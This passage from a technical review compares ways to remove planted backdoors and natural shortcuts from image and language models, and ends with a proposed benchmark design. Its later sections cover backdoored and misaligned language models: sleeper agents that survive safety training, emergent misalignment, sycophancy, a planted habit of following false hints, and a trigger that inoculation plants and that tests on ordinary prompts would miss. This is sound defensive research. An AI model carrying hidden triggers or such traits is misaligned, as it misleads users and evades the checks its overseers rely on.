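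Those experiments poisoned at most 2% of the data. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) poisoned up to 20%, using CLIP, a large pretrained network. With 10% and 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Potion lowered the ASR to about 0.5%, but it also lowered clean accuracy to about 10%, which a model would score by always giving the same answer. The comparison put Potion at a disadvantage because Potion normally also measures importance on the original training data, which this test assumed were no longer available.

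Their own method, CUTS, needs no examples from the training set. It takes a small set of other images, adds the trigger and the false label, and fine-tunes the network on them to strengthen the backdoor. The resulting change in the weights, τ, approximates the direction of the corruption. The corrected weights are θ − ατ, where α is just large enough to reduce the attack success rate on these images to 1%. Averaged over both datasets and three poisoning rates, clean accuracy multiplied by the share of failed attacks was 90.3% for CUTS, 54.5% for Potion and zero for fine-tuning on clean images. Other images can replace the training examples because the network responds to the trigger on any image, but the developer has to know what the trigger is.

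### A map with two axes

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, arrange such tasks on a map with two axes. One is the *discovery rate*, the share of corrupted examples that someone has found. The other is *statistical regularity*, which describes how much the corrupted examples have in common. They suggest measuring it with a consistency score:

C(x, y) = average of P( a network trained without (x, y) predicts y for x ),

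where y is the label in the corrupted data and the average covers training sets with different numbers of other corrupted examples. A stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" would score high, because a network that has seen other signs like it will give the same false label. A truck that someone labelled "frog" by mistake would score low, since a network that had not seen this example would say "truck". In their experiments, random label errors represent low regularity, interclass confusion medium regularity and a trigger high regularity.

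Potion works when errors share a pattern but fails when they are random, because the network memorises random errors one by one, in weights scattered through all its layers. Potion keeps altering weights until the identified errors disappear, and by then it has ruined the network.

*Example-tied dropout* has the opposite strengths. It changes how the model is trained, so the developer has to adopt it before anyone finds a corrupted example. In every layer, all examples share one group of neurons, and each example also uses its own fixed, random selection from a second group. The model tends to store a label error that concerns one image in that image's own selection. After training, the developer switches off the whole second group, which removes most of these errors. A trigger occurs in many images, so the shared neurons learn it like any other useful feature, and it remains in the model.

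Leftover examples also do more harm when their errors are more regular. A few triggered images in the remaining data are enough to teach the network a rule that it applies to every triggered input, whereas a leftover random error mostly affects its own image. Retraining therefore fails more abruptly as regularity increases.

### Redirecting the corruption

Methods that never train on the remaining data, such as Potion, have no way of repairing the damage they do. Methods that do train on it relearn the trigger from the images nobody found. REM accepts that this relearning will happen and tries to control where:

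1. **Expand.** Add new neurons with random weights to every layer.
2. **Remove.** Train the original part of the network away from the false labels of the found examples, without using any other data, until it gives those labels to fewer than 20% of them. This also lowers accuracy on clean images.
3. **Repair with redirection.** Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the found examples with their false labels. The found examples all pass through the same selection of new neurons, which becomes a channel for the corruption. Every other example gets its own random selection. An extra term in the loss keeps the original part from relearning the false labels.
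4. **Drop.** After up to ten rounds of removal and repair, delete the new neurons.

In a trigger test where half of the poisoned images had been found, the original part of the network at first gave the false label to 99.0% of the poisoned images. After five rounds, this had fallen to about 10%, which is chance level, while the enlarged network still produced the false labels. Undiscovered images are the weak point because each selection contains a fifth of the new neurons, so an undiscovered image shares on average only a fifth of its selection with the channel. A version of REM given every corrupted image in advance did slightly better.

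The table gives average results, in percent, for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 over all three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates. "Healed" means accuracy on the corrupted training images, judged by their true labels. The combined score is the average product of healed accuracy and clean test accuracy. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the discovered examples.

| Method | Healed | Clean accuracy | Combined score |
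|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 | 55.5 |
| Example-tied dropout alone | 57.0 | 88.0 | 50.1 |
| Retraining without the found examples | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 |
| SCRUB | 47.1 | 90.7 | 42.7 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 | 36.2 |
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 |

Potion was built for triggers and does well on them, but it ranks last among the corrections because two thirds of the score come from other tasks. Schoepf and colleagues themselves point out that the average hides where a method fails, since gradient ascent beats most older methods on average but fails across whole regions of the map. The order below REM also depends on the settings. In another set of runs, where each example used fewer of the reserve neurons, Potion came second with 67.7, behind REM with 76.4.

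They measured healing on training images because random errors barely affect predictions on new images. For triggers, the results on training and test images were closely related, so it matters little which set is used.

### Where a natural shortcut would lie

Neither benchmark includes a natural shortcut, so its place on the map is an inference. On the regularity axis, the coloured patches in the ISIC archive would lie near the trigger, because a network trained on enough benign lesions with patches will also classify the next patched lesion as benign. Schoepf and colleagues describe regular corruptions as "no different than other concepts the model learns", which fits a shortcut at least as well.

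The other axis, discovery rate, is the share of corrupted examples found, so it doesn't apply here because none of the 8,973 benign images with a patch is corrupted. A developer could still choose to unlearn all of them. Retraining from scratch on the rest would remove the shortcut, since no patches would remain in the training data, but it would discard 41% of the training images. If every benign image had a patch, it would discard the entire class.

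In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) distinguish *untraining*, which removes the influence of particular examples, from *unlearning*, which removes a whole behaviour that the given examples represent. They define the ideal result of unlearning as a network trained without any example of that behaviour. For a backdoor, this means a network never trained on a triggered image with a false label, which is what the developer wants. For the patches, the unwanted behaviour is inferring "benign" from a patch, but the examples that taught it also teach the network what benign lesions look like.

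Methods that push the network away from the given labels would then push it away from correct answers. In the linear traffic-sign models, gradient ascent on a marked stop sign changes the content weight, the cue weight and the offset by equal amounts. In the backdoored model, with weights (1, 2) and offset 0, a step of 0.5 away from the false label gives weights (1.5, 1.5) and an offset of −0.5, and the model classifies all four kinds of sign correctly. In the full-shortcut model, with weights (0.8, −0.4) and offset 0.2, the marked stop signs have the correct label, so ascent pushes them towards "speed limit". At a step of 0.4 the cue weight reaches zero, but the content weight has fallen to 0.4 and the offset has risen to 0.6, so the model classifies every stop sign as a speed limit. Stop signs without a square are misclassified first, at a step of 0.3.

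Potion would have a different problem, which is that the patches are too common. It detects a trigger by looking for outliers among the weights, comparing each weight's importance for the found examples with its importance for the whole training set. Images with patches make up 41% of that set, so no weight can be more than about 2.4 times as important for them as for the whole set, which is too little to produce such outliers. For a trigger on 1% of the images, the limit is 100 times.

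Healing would not show success either, because the uncorrected network already correctly classifies benign lesions that have patches. These benchmarks can therefore only compare methods for removing the effects of false labels, and can't show whether any of those methods would remove a natural shortcut or a clean-label backdoor.

### Unlearning applied to shortcuts

In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make networks with shortcuts forget a whole class, such as waterbirds, when 99.5% of its training images had the typical background. Gradient ascent on the class mostly erased the background instead. A linear classifier became worse at predicting the background from the network's features, and accuracy rose on images of the class with the atypical background. Kwon and colleagues considered this a failure because the network still recognised 35% of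 the class. The result suggests that gradient ascent on correctly labelled images can weaken a shortcut if the network relies on little else, though it also greatly reduces overall accuracy on the class.

In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) adapted four unlearning methods to suppress the link between cue and class instead of a set of examples. The new objective makes the cue harder to predict from the network's features within each class while preserving accuracy on the task. It requires labels for the cue but no false class labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent on Waterbirds, CelebA and SpuCoDogs. In SpuCoDogs, small dogs mostly appear indoors and big dogs outdoors. The number after each slash shows how many percentage points worst-group accuracy fell when Lu and Ji tried to restore the shortcut.

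| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 11.8 / 7.3 | 36.7 / 22.8 | 33.4 / 31.4 |
| Group DRO | 64.0 / 8.7 | 82.6 / 23.7 | 85.6 / 10.8 |
| DFR | 81.3 / 9.2 | 81.7 / 24.5 | 86.0 / 11.4 |
| NegGrad+, adapted | 38.9 / 28.2 | 81.8 / 35.7 | 70.6 / 36.2 |
| SCRUB, adapted | 28.3 / 19.9 | 57.2 / 32.8 | 55.8 / 45.8 |
| SalUn, adapted | 20.6 / 12.8 | 82.8 / 28.9 | 68.0 / 44.4 |
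| SSD, adapted | 36.8 / 20.1 | 81.1 / 47.8 | 64.6 / 21.0 |

Three of the adapted methods matched DFR on CelebA, but all four were far behind it on the other datasets. The starting point on Waterbirds was unusually low, at 11.8% compared with the 74.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues report for the same architecture, so these figures don't apply to better-trained networks.

Lu and Ji reversed the idea behind P-ClArC to bring the shortcut back. They found the direction that separates images with different values of the cue within a class, tripled each image's component along it, and passed the result to the unchanged final layer. Doing the same along random directions had almost no effect. The cue was also about as easy to read from the features as before correction. On Waterbirds, a linear classifier identified the background within each class 84.6% of the time on average, compared with 85.0%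 after standard training. The methods had therefore mostly weakened the network's use of the cue rather than removing it from the features. But tripling is a severe test, and a network that starts with low accuracy has less accuracy to lose, which is probably why standard training looks robust on Waterbirds. DFR did worst, with a fall of 31.8 points, when the team put date stamps on melanoma images from ISIC2019 to simulate a shortcut.

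Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, avoid the need for bad examples by treating the cue itself as a class to forget. They copy the network and retrain the copy's last layer to recognise the cue, for example water or land behind a bird. This identifies the connection that contributes most to recognising it. They then change that one weight in the original network from w towards

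w′ = −( ‖**w**‖² − w² + 1 ) / w,

where **w** contains all the weights leading to the same output. Going all the way would turn the class boundary at right angles to its old position, so a setting r determines how far the weight moves. Worst-group accuracy reached 93.2% on Waterbirds and 84.9% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR.

Hakemi and colleagues' method needs some images labeled with both class and cue, though they say it needs no group labels. The edit itself requires only images that show the cue, but they use the labels to choose r, by checking when the worst group's accuracy overtakes another group's.

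## Planted and learned cues in language models

In text, a cue can be a single word. A well-known natural shortcut comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers often used words such as "no" and "never" when writing hypotheses that contradicted the premise, and models learned to predict "contradiction" from those words. An attacker who inserts the rare token "mb" into film reviews and labels them "negative" creates the same pattern in the data, in which a word occurs too often with one label.

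### Filtering by correlation

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, used this likeness to filter training data. For each word a and label y, they compute

z = ( p̂(y | a) − p(y) ) / √( p(y)(1 − p(y)) / n ).

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂(y | a) is the share of those with label y, and p(y) is the share of the whole training set with that label. Suppose half of all reviews are negative. A word that appears in 100 reviews, 60 of them negative, has a z-score of 2. A trigger in 10,000 reviews, all labelled negative, has a z-score of 100.

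The filter flags words whose z-scores are about 18 or more standard deviations from the mean, and discards the training examples in which a flagged word appears with the suspicious label. A second filter does the same for grammatical structures. Neither requires a trained model or a trusted set of clean examples.

He and colleagues tested both filters in sequence against three attacks, each at a poisoning rate of 20%, with the pretrained language model BERT as the classifier. One attack inserted rare words, another inserted a fixed sentence, and the third rephrased the text to begin with a subordinate clause. Without a defence, the ASR was at least 95.9% for every attack. The table shows the ASR (in percent) after filtering and, after the slash, the ASR of a model trained on unpoisoned data.

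| Dataset | Task | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment of film reviews | 9.0 / 9.0 | 3.4 / 2.9 | 29.7 / 16.9 |
| OLID | offensive language | 32.8 / 32.6 | 37.1 / 38.5 | 59.3 / 59.0 |
| AG News | topic of news stories | 0.7 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 99.5 / 4.1 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 5.6 / 5.4 | 5.2 / 4.2 | 19.1 / 3.9 |

When the triggers were inserted words or sentences, filtering worked about as well as training on data with no poison. The rephrasing attack on AG News still worked because the filters missed 7.2% of the poisoned examples, which was enough for the model to learn the trigger. On QNLI they missed only 0.5%, or about 100 examples, but the attack success rate was still 19.1% in BERT and 60.3% in RoBERTa, a related model. Filtered data that is safe for one model can therefore be unsafe for another.

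The statistic can't distinguish a trigger from a word that predicts the label for a good reason, as "dreadful" does in a film review. Only the high threshold protects such words. This works well when the triggers are rare words. In that case, the word filter alone discarded no clean examples on three datasets and 3.6% on AG News. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, "I watched this movie" on SST-2, the word filter discarded 24.6% of the clean examples, probably because those words are common in film reviews. The two filters together discarded 3.5% to 37.6% of the clean examples, although clean accuracy hardly changed.

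A natural shortcut would be harder to filter out. Negation words are also ordinary, informative words, so a threshold low enough to catch them would catch many other words. The discarded examples would also be correctly labelled, since a hypothesis containing "never" often does contradict the premise. When He and colleagues filtered unpoisoned OLID data, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.2%, and they suggest the filter may have removed natural spurious correlations. Results varied by up to half a point between runs, so the gain is too small to support this.

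### How far a planted token stands out

In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) combined a planted token with natural shortcut words in one dataset. They used MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs for natural language inference, and added a double quotation mark to the hypothesis in 10% of the "entailment" examples (those where the premise implies the hypothesis). They call this a backdoor, but they left the labels unchanged, so it is a simulated shortcut in this report's terms.

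They rank words by local mutual information,

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) ),

which is high for words that are both frequent and strongly tied to one label. The quotation mark's score was "much higher" than those of the natural shortcut words, though they give no figure. The formula suggests one reason. Nearly every example with the mark has the same label, so the logarithm is close to its maximum, which is log 3 or about 1.10 for three equally common labels. For a negation word that goes with "contradiction" 60% of the time, it is only 0.59.

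When Du and colleagues added the mark to every test hypothesis, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, answered "entailment" every time. Natural shortcuts had a much smaller effect on the same kind of model. Trained on the original data, it scored 82.4% on ordinary test pairs and 73.0% on a harder set in which the hypothesis alone doesn't give the answer away. The comparison is rough because the first test adds a cue and the second removes cues.

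Marking a tenth of one class was enough to teach the model the cue here, whereas Turner and colleagues marked a quarter of a CIFAR-10 class with little effect. Inference is harder than recognising CIFAR-10 photographs, so the model predicts the label less well from the content and gains more from using a cue. A tenth of the "entailment" class is also about 13,000 examples, many more than Turner and colleagues marked.

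The correction first estimates how strongly the model relies on shortcut words in each training example. It then trains a second copy of the model on the first one's predictions, which it makes less confident where that reliance is strong. With the mark present, accuracy rose from 0% to 30.5% on contradictions and from 0% to 17.5% on neutral pairs. On the harder set without planted marks, it rose from 73.0% to 73.6%. The planted cue left far more accuracy to recover, but the model still misclassified most of the marked contradictions and neutral pairs after correction.

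### Product of experts and flipped labels

*Product-of-experts* debiasing trains two models together. A weak model learns the easy cues, and the main model learns what the weak one can't explain. If the weak model gives the labels probabilities b and the main model gives them p, training uses the combination

p̂ = softmax( log p + β log b ),

where β sets the weak model's influence. Afterwards, only the main model remains in use. Suppose β is 1, there are two labels, and the weak model gives the training label 95%. If the main model is undecided, the combined probability is also 95%. The push on the main model is proportional to 1 − p̂, so it is a tenth of what it would be without the weak model (0.05 instead of 0.5).

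This works reasonably well on natural shortcuts. In Du and colleagues' comparison, it raised BERT's accuracy from 75.4% to 77.1% on the harder MNLI set and from 52.2% to 58.6% on HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap. Ordinary accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.2%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, applied the method to backdoors, using the first few layers of BERT as the weak model. They argue that flipped labels create a problem that natural shortcuts don't. When the weak model explains examples through a natural shortcut, their labels are correct, so the main model only loses some useful training signal. Poisoned examples have false labels, so any signal that remains from them trains the main model towards the wrong answer, and those that the weak model misses do so at full strength.

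They therefore added a step for handling noisy labels and compared four versions. *R-Drop* penalises the model if its answer changes when random neurons are switched off. *Label smoothing* makes the labels slightly less certain. *Reweighting* gives less weight to examples on which the weak model is confident. *Symmetric cross-entropy* treats the model's own predictions as partial evidence about the true label. The table shows each version's average results, in percent, over three datasets and four attacks.

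| Training | ASR | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, AG News only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, no defence | 98.9 | 89.1 | 94.4 |
| Product of experts alone | 12.8 | 87.6 | 90.4 |
| with R-Drop | 8.5 | 89.1 | 92.7 |
| with label smoothing | 8.8 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| with reweighting | 9.6 | 89.4 | 93.6 |
| with symmetric cross-entropy | 14.7 | 89.3 | 93.4 |
| Unpoisoned data, no defence | 9.3 | 89.7 | 94.5 |

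The shortcut method provides most of the defense against the trigger, and the noise step mainly restores clean accuracy. The noise step can also make the attack more successful. Symmetric cross-entropy raised the average ASR, and label smoothing raised the ASR for the fixed-sentence trigger on SST-2 from 18.2% to 23.9%.

Results on unpoisoned data support the explanation. Product of experts alone stayed within 0.2 points of ordinary training, so the accuracy loss appears only with poisoned data. But Liu and colleagues didn't test the same triggers with correct labels, which would have separated the effect of the flipped labels from that of the rest of the attack. R-Drop also raised accuracy by 1.6 points on unpoisoned offensive-language data, so part of its benefit is unrelated to the attack.

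### Unwanted traits in generative models

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) built six datasets of training responses for language models. In each, 95% of the responses combined a desired trait with an undesired one, such as technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice, and the other 5% showed only the desired trait. The datasets involve no attacker or trigger, so they are closest to a simulated shortcut, although the unwanted feature is in the output rather than the input.

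*Inoculation prompting* puts an instruction such as "You give reckless financial advice" before every training example and removes it when the model is in use. The model is meant to associate the bad trait with the instruction and keep the good trait when the instruction is absent. A newer version, *stratified* inoculation prompting, adds the instruction only to the mixed examples. It pairs the clean 5% with varied prompts that don't ask for the bad trait, and repeats those examples until they make up a quarter of the training. The table shows how strongly the bad trait appeared under an ordinary prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100.

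| Undesired trait | Ordinary training | Inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Only clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 69.2 | 47.1 | 22.9 | 20.9 |
| Writing in capitals | 83.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Poetic style | 67.4 | 16.4 | 11.4 | 19.6 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 81.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 | 26.7 |
| Harmful financial advice | 89.9 | 76.7 | 17.4 | 4.8 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 94.7 | 73.3 | 22.9 | 18.1 |

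The last column assumes 20 times as many clean examples as the other methods had. A fairer comparison is training only on the clean 5%, repeated for the same number of steps. This suppressed the undesired traits at least as well as stratified inoculation, but it kept somewhat less of the desired ones, and nearly half of the financial model's responses were too garbled to score.

Inoculation also plants a trigger. The model trained to write French still produced text that was about 91% capitals when given the inoculation prompt. The trait now depends on a cue, so a benchmark that tested only ordinary prompts would miss it.

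Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to find the unwanted factor without labels. Their method, GRASP, has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, using small updates to its weight matrices.
2. For each matrix, find the strongest single direction of the update, given by its leading singular vectors u and v.
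3. Discard the updates and train again, removing the part of each gradient g that lies along that direction: g → g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

They prove that this direction approximates the unwanted factor under three assumptions. The factor must push the weights the same way in every example, the task must be spread over many different skills, and the factor's push must be much stronger than the task's.

Two tests of GRASP use *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, GRASP cut the share of harmful answers, excluding incoherent ones, from 4.0% to zero and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. In a small model trained on bad medical advice, it cut the share from 2.7% to 0.5%.

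The third test used Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% right-leaning and 30% neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions from 0.34 to 0.47, while GRASP kept it to 0.40. The posts are natural, but the researchers created the skew by selecting them, so this shortcut is also simulated.

None of the three tests uses a backdoor, and the assumptions suggest that GRASP would do worse on one. A trigger in 1% of the examples contributes to only 1% of the gradients, so it may not determine the strongest direction. The proof also doesn't cover correlations that the pretrained model already predicts, so it leaves out some natural shortcuts.

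### Planted test models as stand-ins

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that backdoors planted in language models could survive safety training. Researchers now often plant a fault to study how to find or remove it, and call the resulting model a *model organism*. The main argument for planting faults is that researchers then know the right answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) argues that naturally occurring misalignment is hard to evaluate because the ground truth is often unknown and other variables are difficult to control.

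Later results on removal are more encouraging when the developer knows the cue. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained two models to follow false hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a senior MIT researcher had given (E) as the answer. They then tried to remove this behavior with 1,000 questions that contained such hints. The *exploit rate* is the share of questions, among those the model answers correctly without the hint, on which it switches to the hinted wrong answer when the hint is added. All figures are in percent.

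| Stage or correction | GPT-OSS-20B: exploit rate | Qwen3-4B: exploit rate | Qwen3-4B: accuracy without hint | Qwen3-4B: accuracy with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 26.1 | 19.8 | 53.8 | 42.9 |
| After planting | 70.3 | 71.9 | 46.8 | 9.7 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 5.9 | 3.9 | 47.4 | 45.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7 | 0.6 | 39.5 | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6 | 74.8 | 25.1 | 1.3 |
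| PEARL | 2.0 | 1.6 | 49.7 | 48.1 |

PEARL, the paper's method, is reinforcement learning in which the model also has to continue from partway through recorded bad answers, so that it practises recovering from them. Gradient ascent stopped Qwen3-4B from choosing the planted option, but the model then answered almost no hinted questions correctly.

The first row is the most relevant to natural faults. Both models followed some hints before anyone planted the habit, and fine-tuning on correct answers brought the exploit rate far below its starting level. Training against the planted habit therefore also removed much of a natural one. This is a favourable case, because the natural and planted habits responded to the same hints and the correction data included the same four kinds of hint.

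He and colleagues also tested a model with emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. This fault has no particular cue, so they could use only general safety data, and the ranking of methods changed. PEARL had its clearest advantage on this model, whereas plain fine-tuning was more durable for the hint habit in Qwen3-4B when they retrained the model heavily on the original cheating examples. If rankings differ between two faults planted by the same team, one planted fault is a poor basis for predicting how methods will rank on a natural one.

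The main argument against planted models is that their faults, like the planted triggers in code models, are unusually narrow and strong. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Comparing their activations with those of the original models, even on unrelated text, revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong compared with those of realistic training, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Narrow fine-tuning can affect correction as well as detection, since it makes the unwanted factor more likely to dominate the weight update, which GRASP, for instance, depends on.

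Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training recipe can also make a planted fault harder to detect. Across 19 models with harmless planted quirks, a tool that reads likely words from a model's internal activations did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A damaged test model can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. They advise against mixing in chat data arbitrarily, because this sometimes made the model worse at general chat in their tests. They recommend training on pairs of better and worse responses and then averaging the new weights with the original ones, which weakens the fault and brings the model closer to an ordinary one.

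A planted fault can also imitate the way a natural one arises. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* trained one model only on conversations in which the user gave a correct answer and the model confirmed it, then tested whether the model would also confirm wrong answers. As with a natural shortcut, every training response was correct, but the researchers still knew which cue to test.

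## How to design and report a benchmark with both conditions

A correction method can rank first on one shortcut benchmark and close to last on another. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared the worst-group accuracies that *Change is Hard* reported for 22 methods. DFR ranked first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++, and scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated across methods. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA had only a mild positive correlation.

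Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a valid shortcut benchmark:

- *ERM failure*: ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), must leave some groups with clearly lower accuracy than others.
- *Discriminative power*: different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark must agree with benchmarks that measure something similar, and agree less with those that measure something else.

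To judge similarity, they train two networks on each dataset, one in the ordinary way and one that gives examples from small groups more weight. They then compute

K = log( P_reweighted(labels of the worst group) / P_ordinary(labels of the worst group) ),

where each P is the probability that a network gives to the true labels. K is high if the shortcut is the main reason the task is hard. It is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. NICO++ is apparently hard for other reasons, which may be why it ranks methods so differently.

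Eight of 11 benchmarks met all three requirements. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, met none. MultiNLI failed on convergent validity, as did a set of animal and plant photographs that Bell and colleagues built to contain no usable shortcut. MultiNLI's failure is less certain because it is a text benchmark, and K is not comparable between text and image networks.

Their advice is to compute K for one's own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that does best on it. This gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight test datasets, but the support is weak. The chosen methods averaged 71.8% worst-group accuracy over the eight datasets, compared with 72.3% for always using the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks and 71.5% for always using the one with the best average over all benchmarks.

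If results differ across shortcut benchmarks, we can't assume that a backdoor score will hold for shortcuts. K doesn't make the two conditions comparable either, because the reweighted network requires correctly labelled examples of the worst group, and backdoor data with flipped labels contain none.

*OoD-Bench* (2021) is a precedent for reporting two conditions separately. It compared 15 methods with ordinary training on two kinds of dataset: those where new features appear at test time, and those where a feature's relation to the label changes, as with a shortcut. No method beat ordinary training on both kinds, but the margins were small. Group DRO's lead on the shortcut datasets came from only one of them, where it scored 32.5% against 29.9% for ordinary training.

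### A crossed design

The following design is a proposal based on the evidence so far, not an established standard. It uses one cue, one pair of classes and one architecture. The coloured patches in the ISIC archive are a suitable cue because they occur naturally and experimenters can also paste them into other lesion images.

Every training set has 2,000 images labelled "benign" and 1,000 labelled "malignant". The prevalence is the share of "benign" images that have a patch, set at 1%, 10% or 50% (20, 200 or 1,000 images). The images with a pasted patch show benign lesions in the correct-label arms and malignant lesions in the flipped-label arms. The images without a patch are the same in both, so at each prevalence the two training sets differ only in the lesions under the pasted patches. The flipped-label arm with 50% prevalence needs the most malignant images. It uses 2,000 of the archive's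 2,506, which leaves 506 for correction, tuning and testing.

A seventh arm contains the natural shortcut. It has 1,000 benign lesions photographed with a patch, 1,000 without one, and the same malignant images as the other arms.

Two kinds of control are also necessary. The first is a network trained without any patches, because Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri found that adding a pattern to test images lowered accuracy even in networks that had never seen it in training, especially if the pattern was large. The second is a set of networks trained on the same false labels but without patches, because false labels can do damage on their own.

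Each network then classifies benign and malignant test lesions, with and without a pasted patch, before and after correction. All arms therefore use the same measures, unlike in most comparisons between backdoors and shortcuts. The table shows which question each comparison answers.

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Flipped and correct labels, same prevalence | Do false labels make the correction easier or harder? |
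| 1%, 10% and 50%, same labelling | Does the number of marked images matter? |
| Effect of flipped labels at 1% and at 50% | Does the effect of false labels depend on prevalence? |
| Natural patches and pasted patches, correct labels, 50% | Can a simulated shortcut stand in for a natural one? |
| Same lesions with and without a patch, same network | Does the corrected network still react to the patch? |
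| Corrected network and network trained without patches | How much of that reaction is due to the patch hiding part of the image? |

A version with more classes, such as the eight in ISIC2019, could also show whether a corrected network predicts the true class or another wrong one.

Earlier studies have varied some of these factors separately. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) built training sets of 2,000 photographs in which the main object and the accompanying object each appeared in half of the photographs. Only the correlation between the two objects changed. Among photographs with the accompanying object, the share that also showed the main object ranged from 2.5% to 97.5%.

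Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, varied how a shortcut in text arises. The cue depended on the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or became linked to it through biased selection of examples. They tested *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which trains on several datasets and penalises the use of features whose relation to the label differs between them. When they reversed the shortcut at test time, IRM beat ordinary training for all three mechanisms on all three datasets, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

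Those gains don't isolate the effect of the mechanism, because the models relied on the shortcut to different degrees beforehand, and a model that has lost more accuracy can regain more. On Amazon reviews, models with ordinary training had an accuracy of 11.7% under the reversed shortcut for one mechanism, and 50.1% and 54.4% for the others.

The crossed design would have the same problem, because equal prevalence does not guarantee equal reliance. When Turner and colleagues added a trigger to a quarter of a class's images without changing their labels or other content, most of their networks barely learned it. If the network ignores the patch in the arm with correct labels and 1% prevalence, researchers should report the patch as "not learned" in that arm.

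A second comparison should therefore match arms by reliance. For example, flipped labels at 1% might produce the same attack success rate as correct labels at 50%. Matching by prevalence measures the full effect of the false labels, including any stronger reliance they cause. When reliance is matched instead, the comparison shows whether false labels matter in some other way, though prevalence then differs. Khaddaj and colleagues made a similar adjustment in their clean-label attacks that left image content unaltered. They marked more images because the attacks would otherwise have been ineffective.

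### What to hold equal or disclose

According to *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026), backdoor studies differ widely in their protocols, measures, assumptions about the attacker and choice of settings. Many of these differences concern the help a method receives. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) points out that most leading methods for cleaning a trained network assume access to extra clean data, which a developer may not have. A benchmark should report the following items and hold them equal where possible.

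| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the method knows the cue | Removing a known trigger is easier than removing an unknown one. |
| Clean images or clean pairs supplied | In the CIFAR-10 backdoor of Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 73.1% with one cleaned image, 30.1% with ten and 13.2% with twenty. |
| Group labels and their source | Some methods need them, and estimated labels can make a correction harmful. |
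| Share of corrupted examples found | Methods that fail at 10% may work at 100%, so Schoepf and colleagues tested ten levels. |
| Data used for tuning | Tuning on images like the test images makes a method look more practical than it is. |
| Accuracy loss allowed | A larger allowance lets a method remove more of the cue. |
| Number of seeds and architectures | Bell and colleagues used three random seeds and Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri used five. Bareeva and colleagues got very different results from three architectures. |
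| Reliance before correction | A network that ignores the cue needs no correction. |

Group labels are a particular difficulty. Delzer and Bender explain that DFR and Group DRO need examples of every combination of class and cue. CAV-based methods need at least one class that appears both with and without the cue, while CFKD can work even when some combinations are missing. None of the seven training sets contains a correctly labeled malignant lesion with a patch, so DFR and Group DRO could not run on them.

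The solution is a separate correction set with the same composition in every arm, for example 50 correctly labelled images of each combination. Methods that assume no knowledge of the cue would get only the images without patches. Running last-layer retraining on both versions of the set would also show whether it fails on rare triggers because it lacks counterexamples or because the features are entangled.

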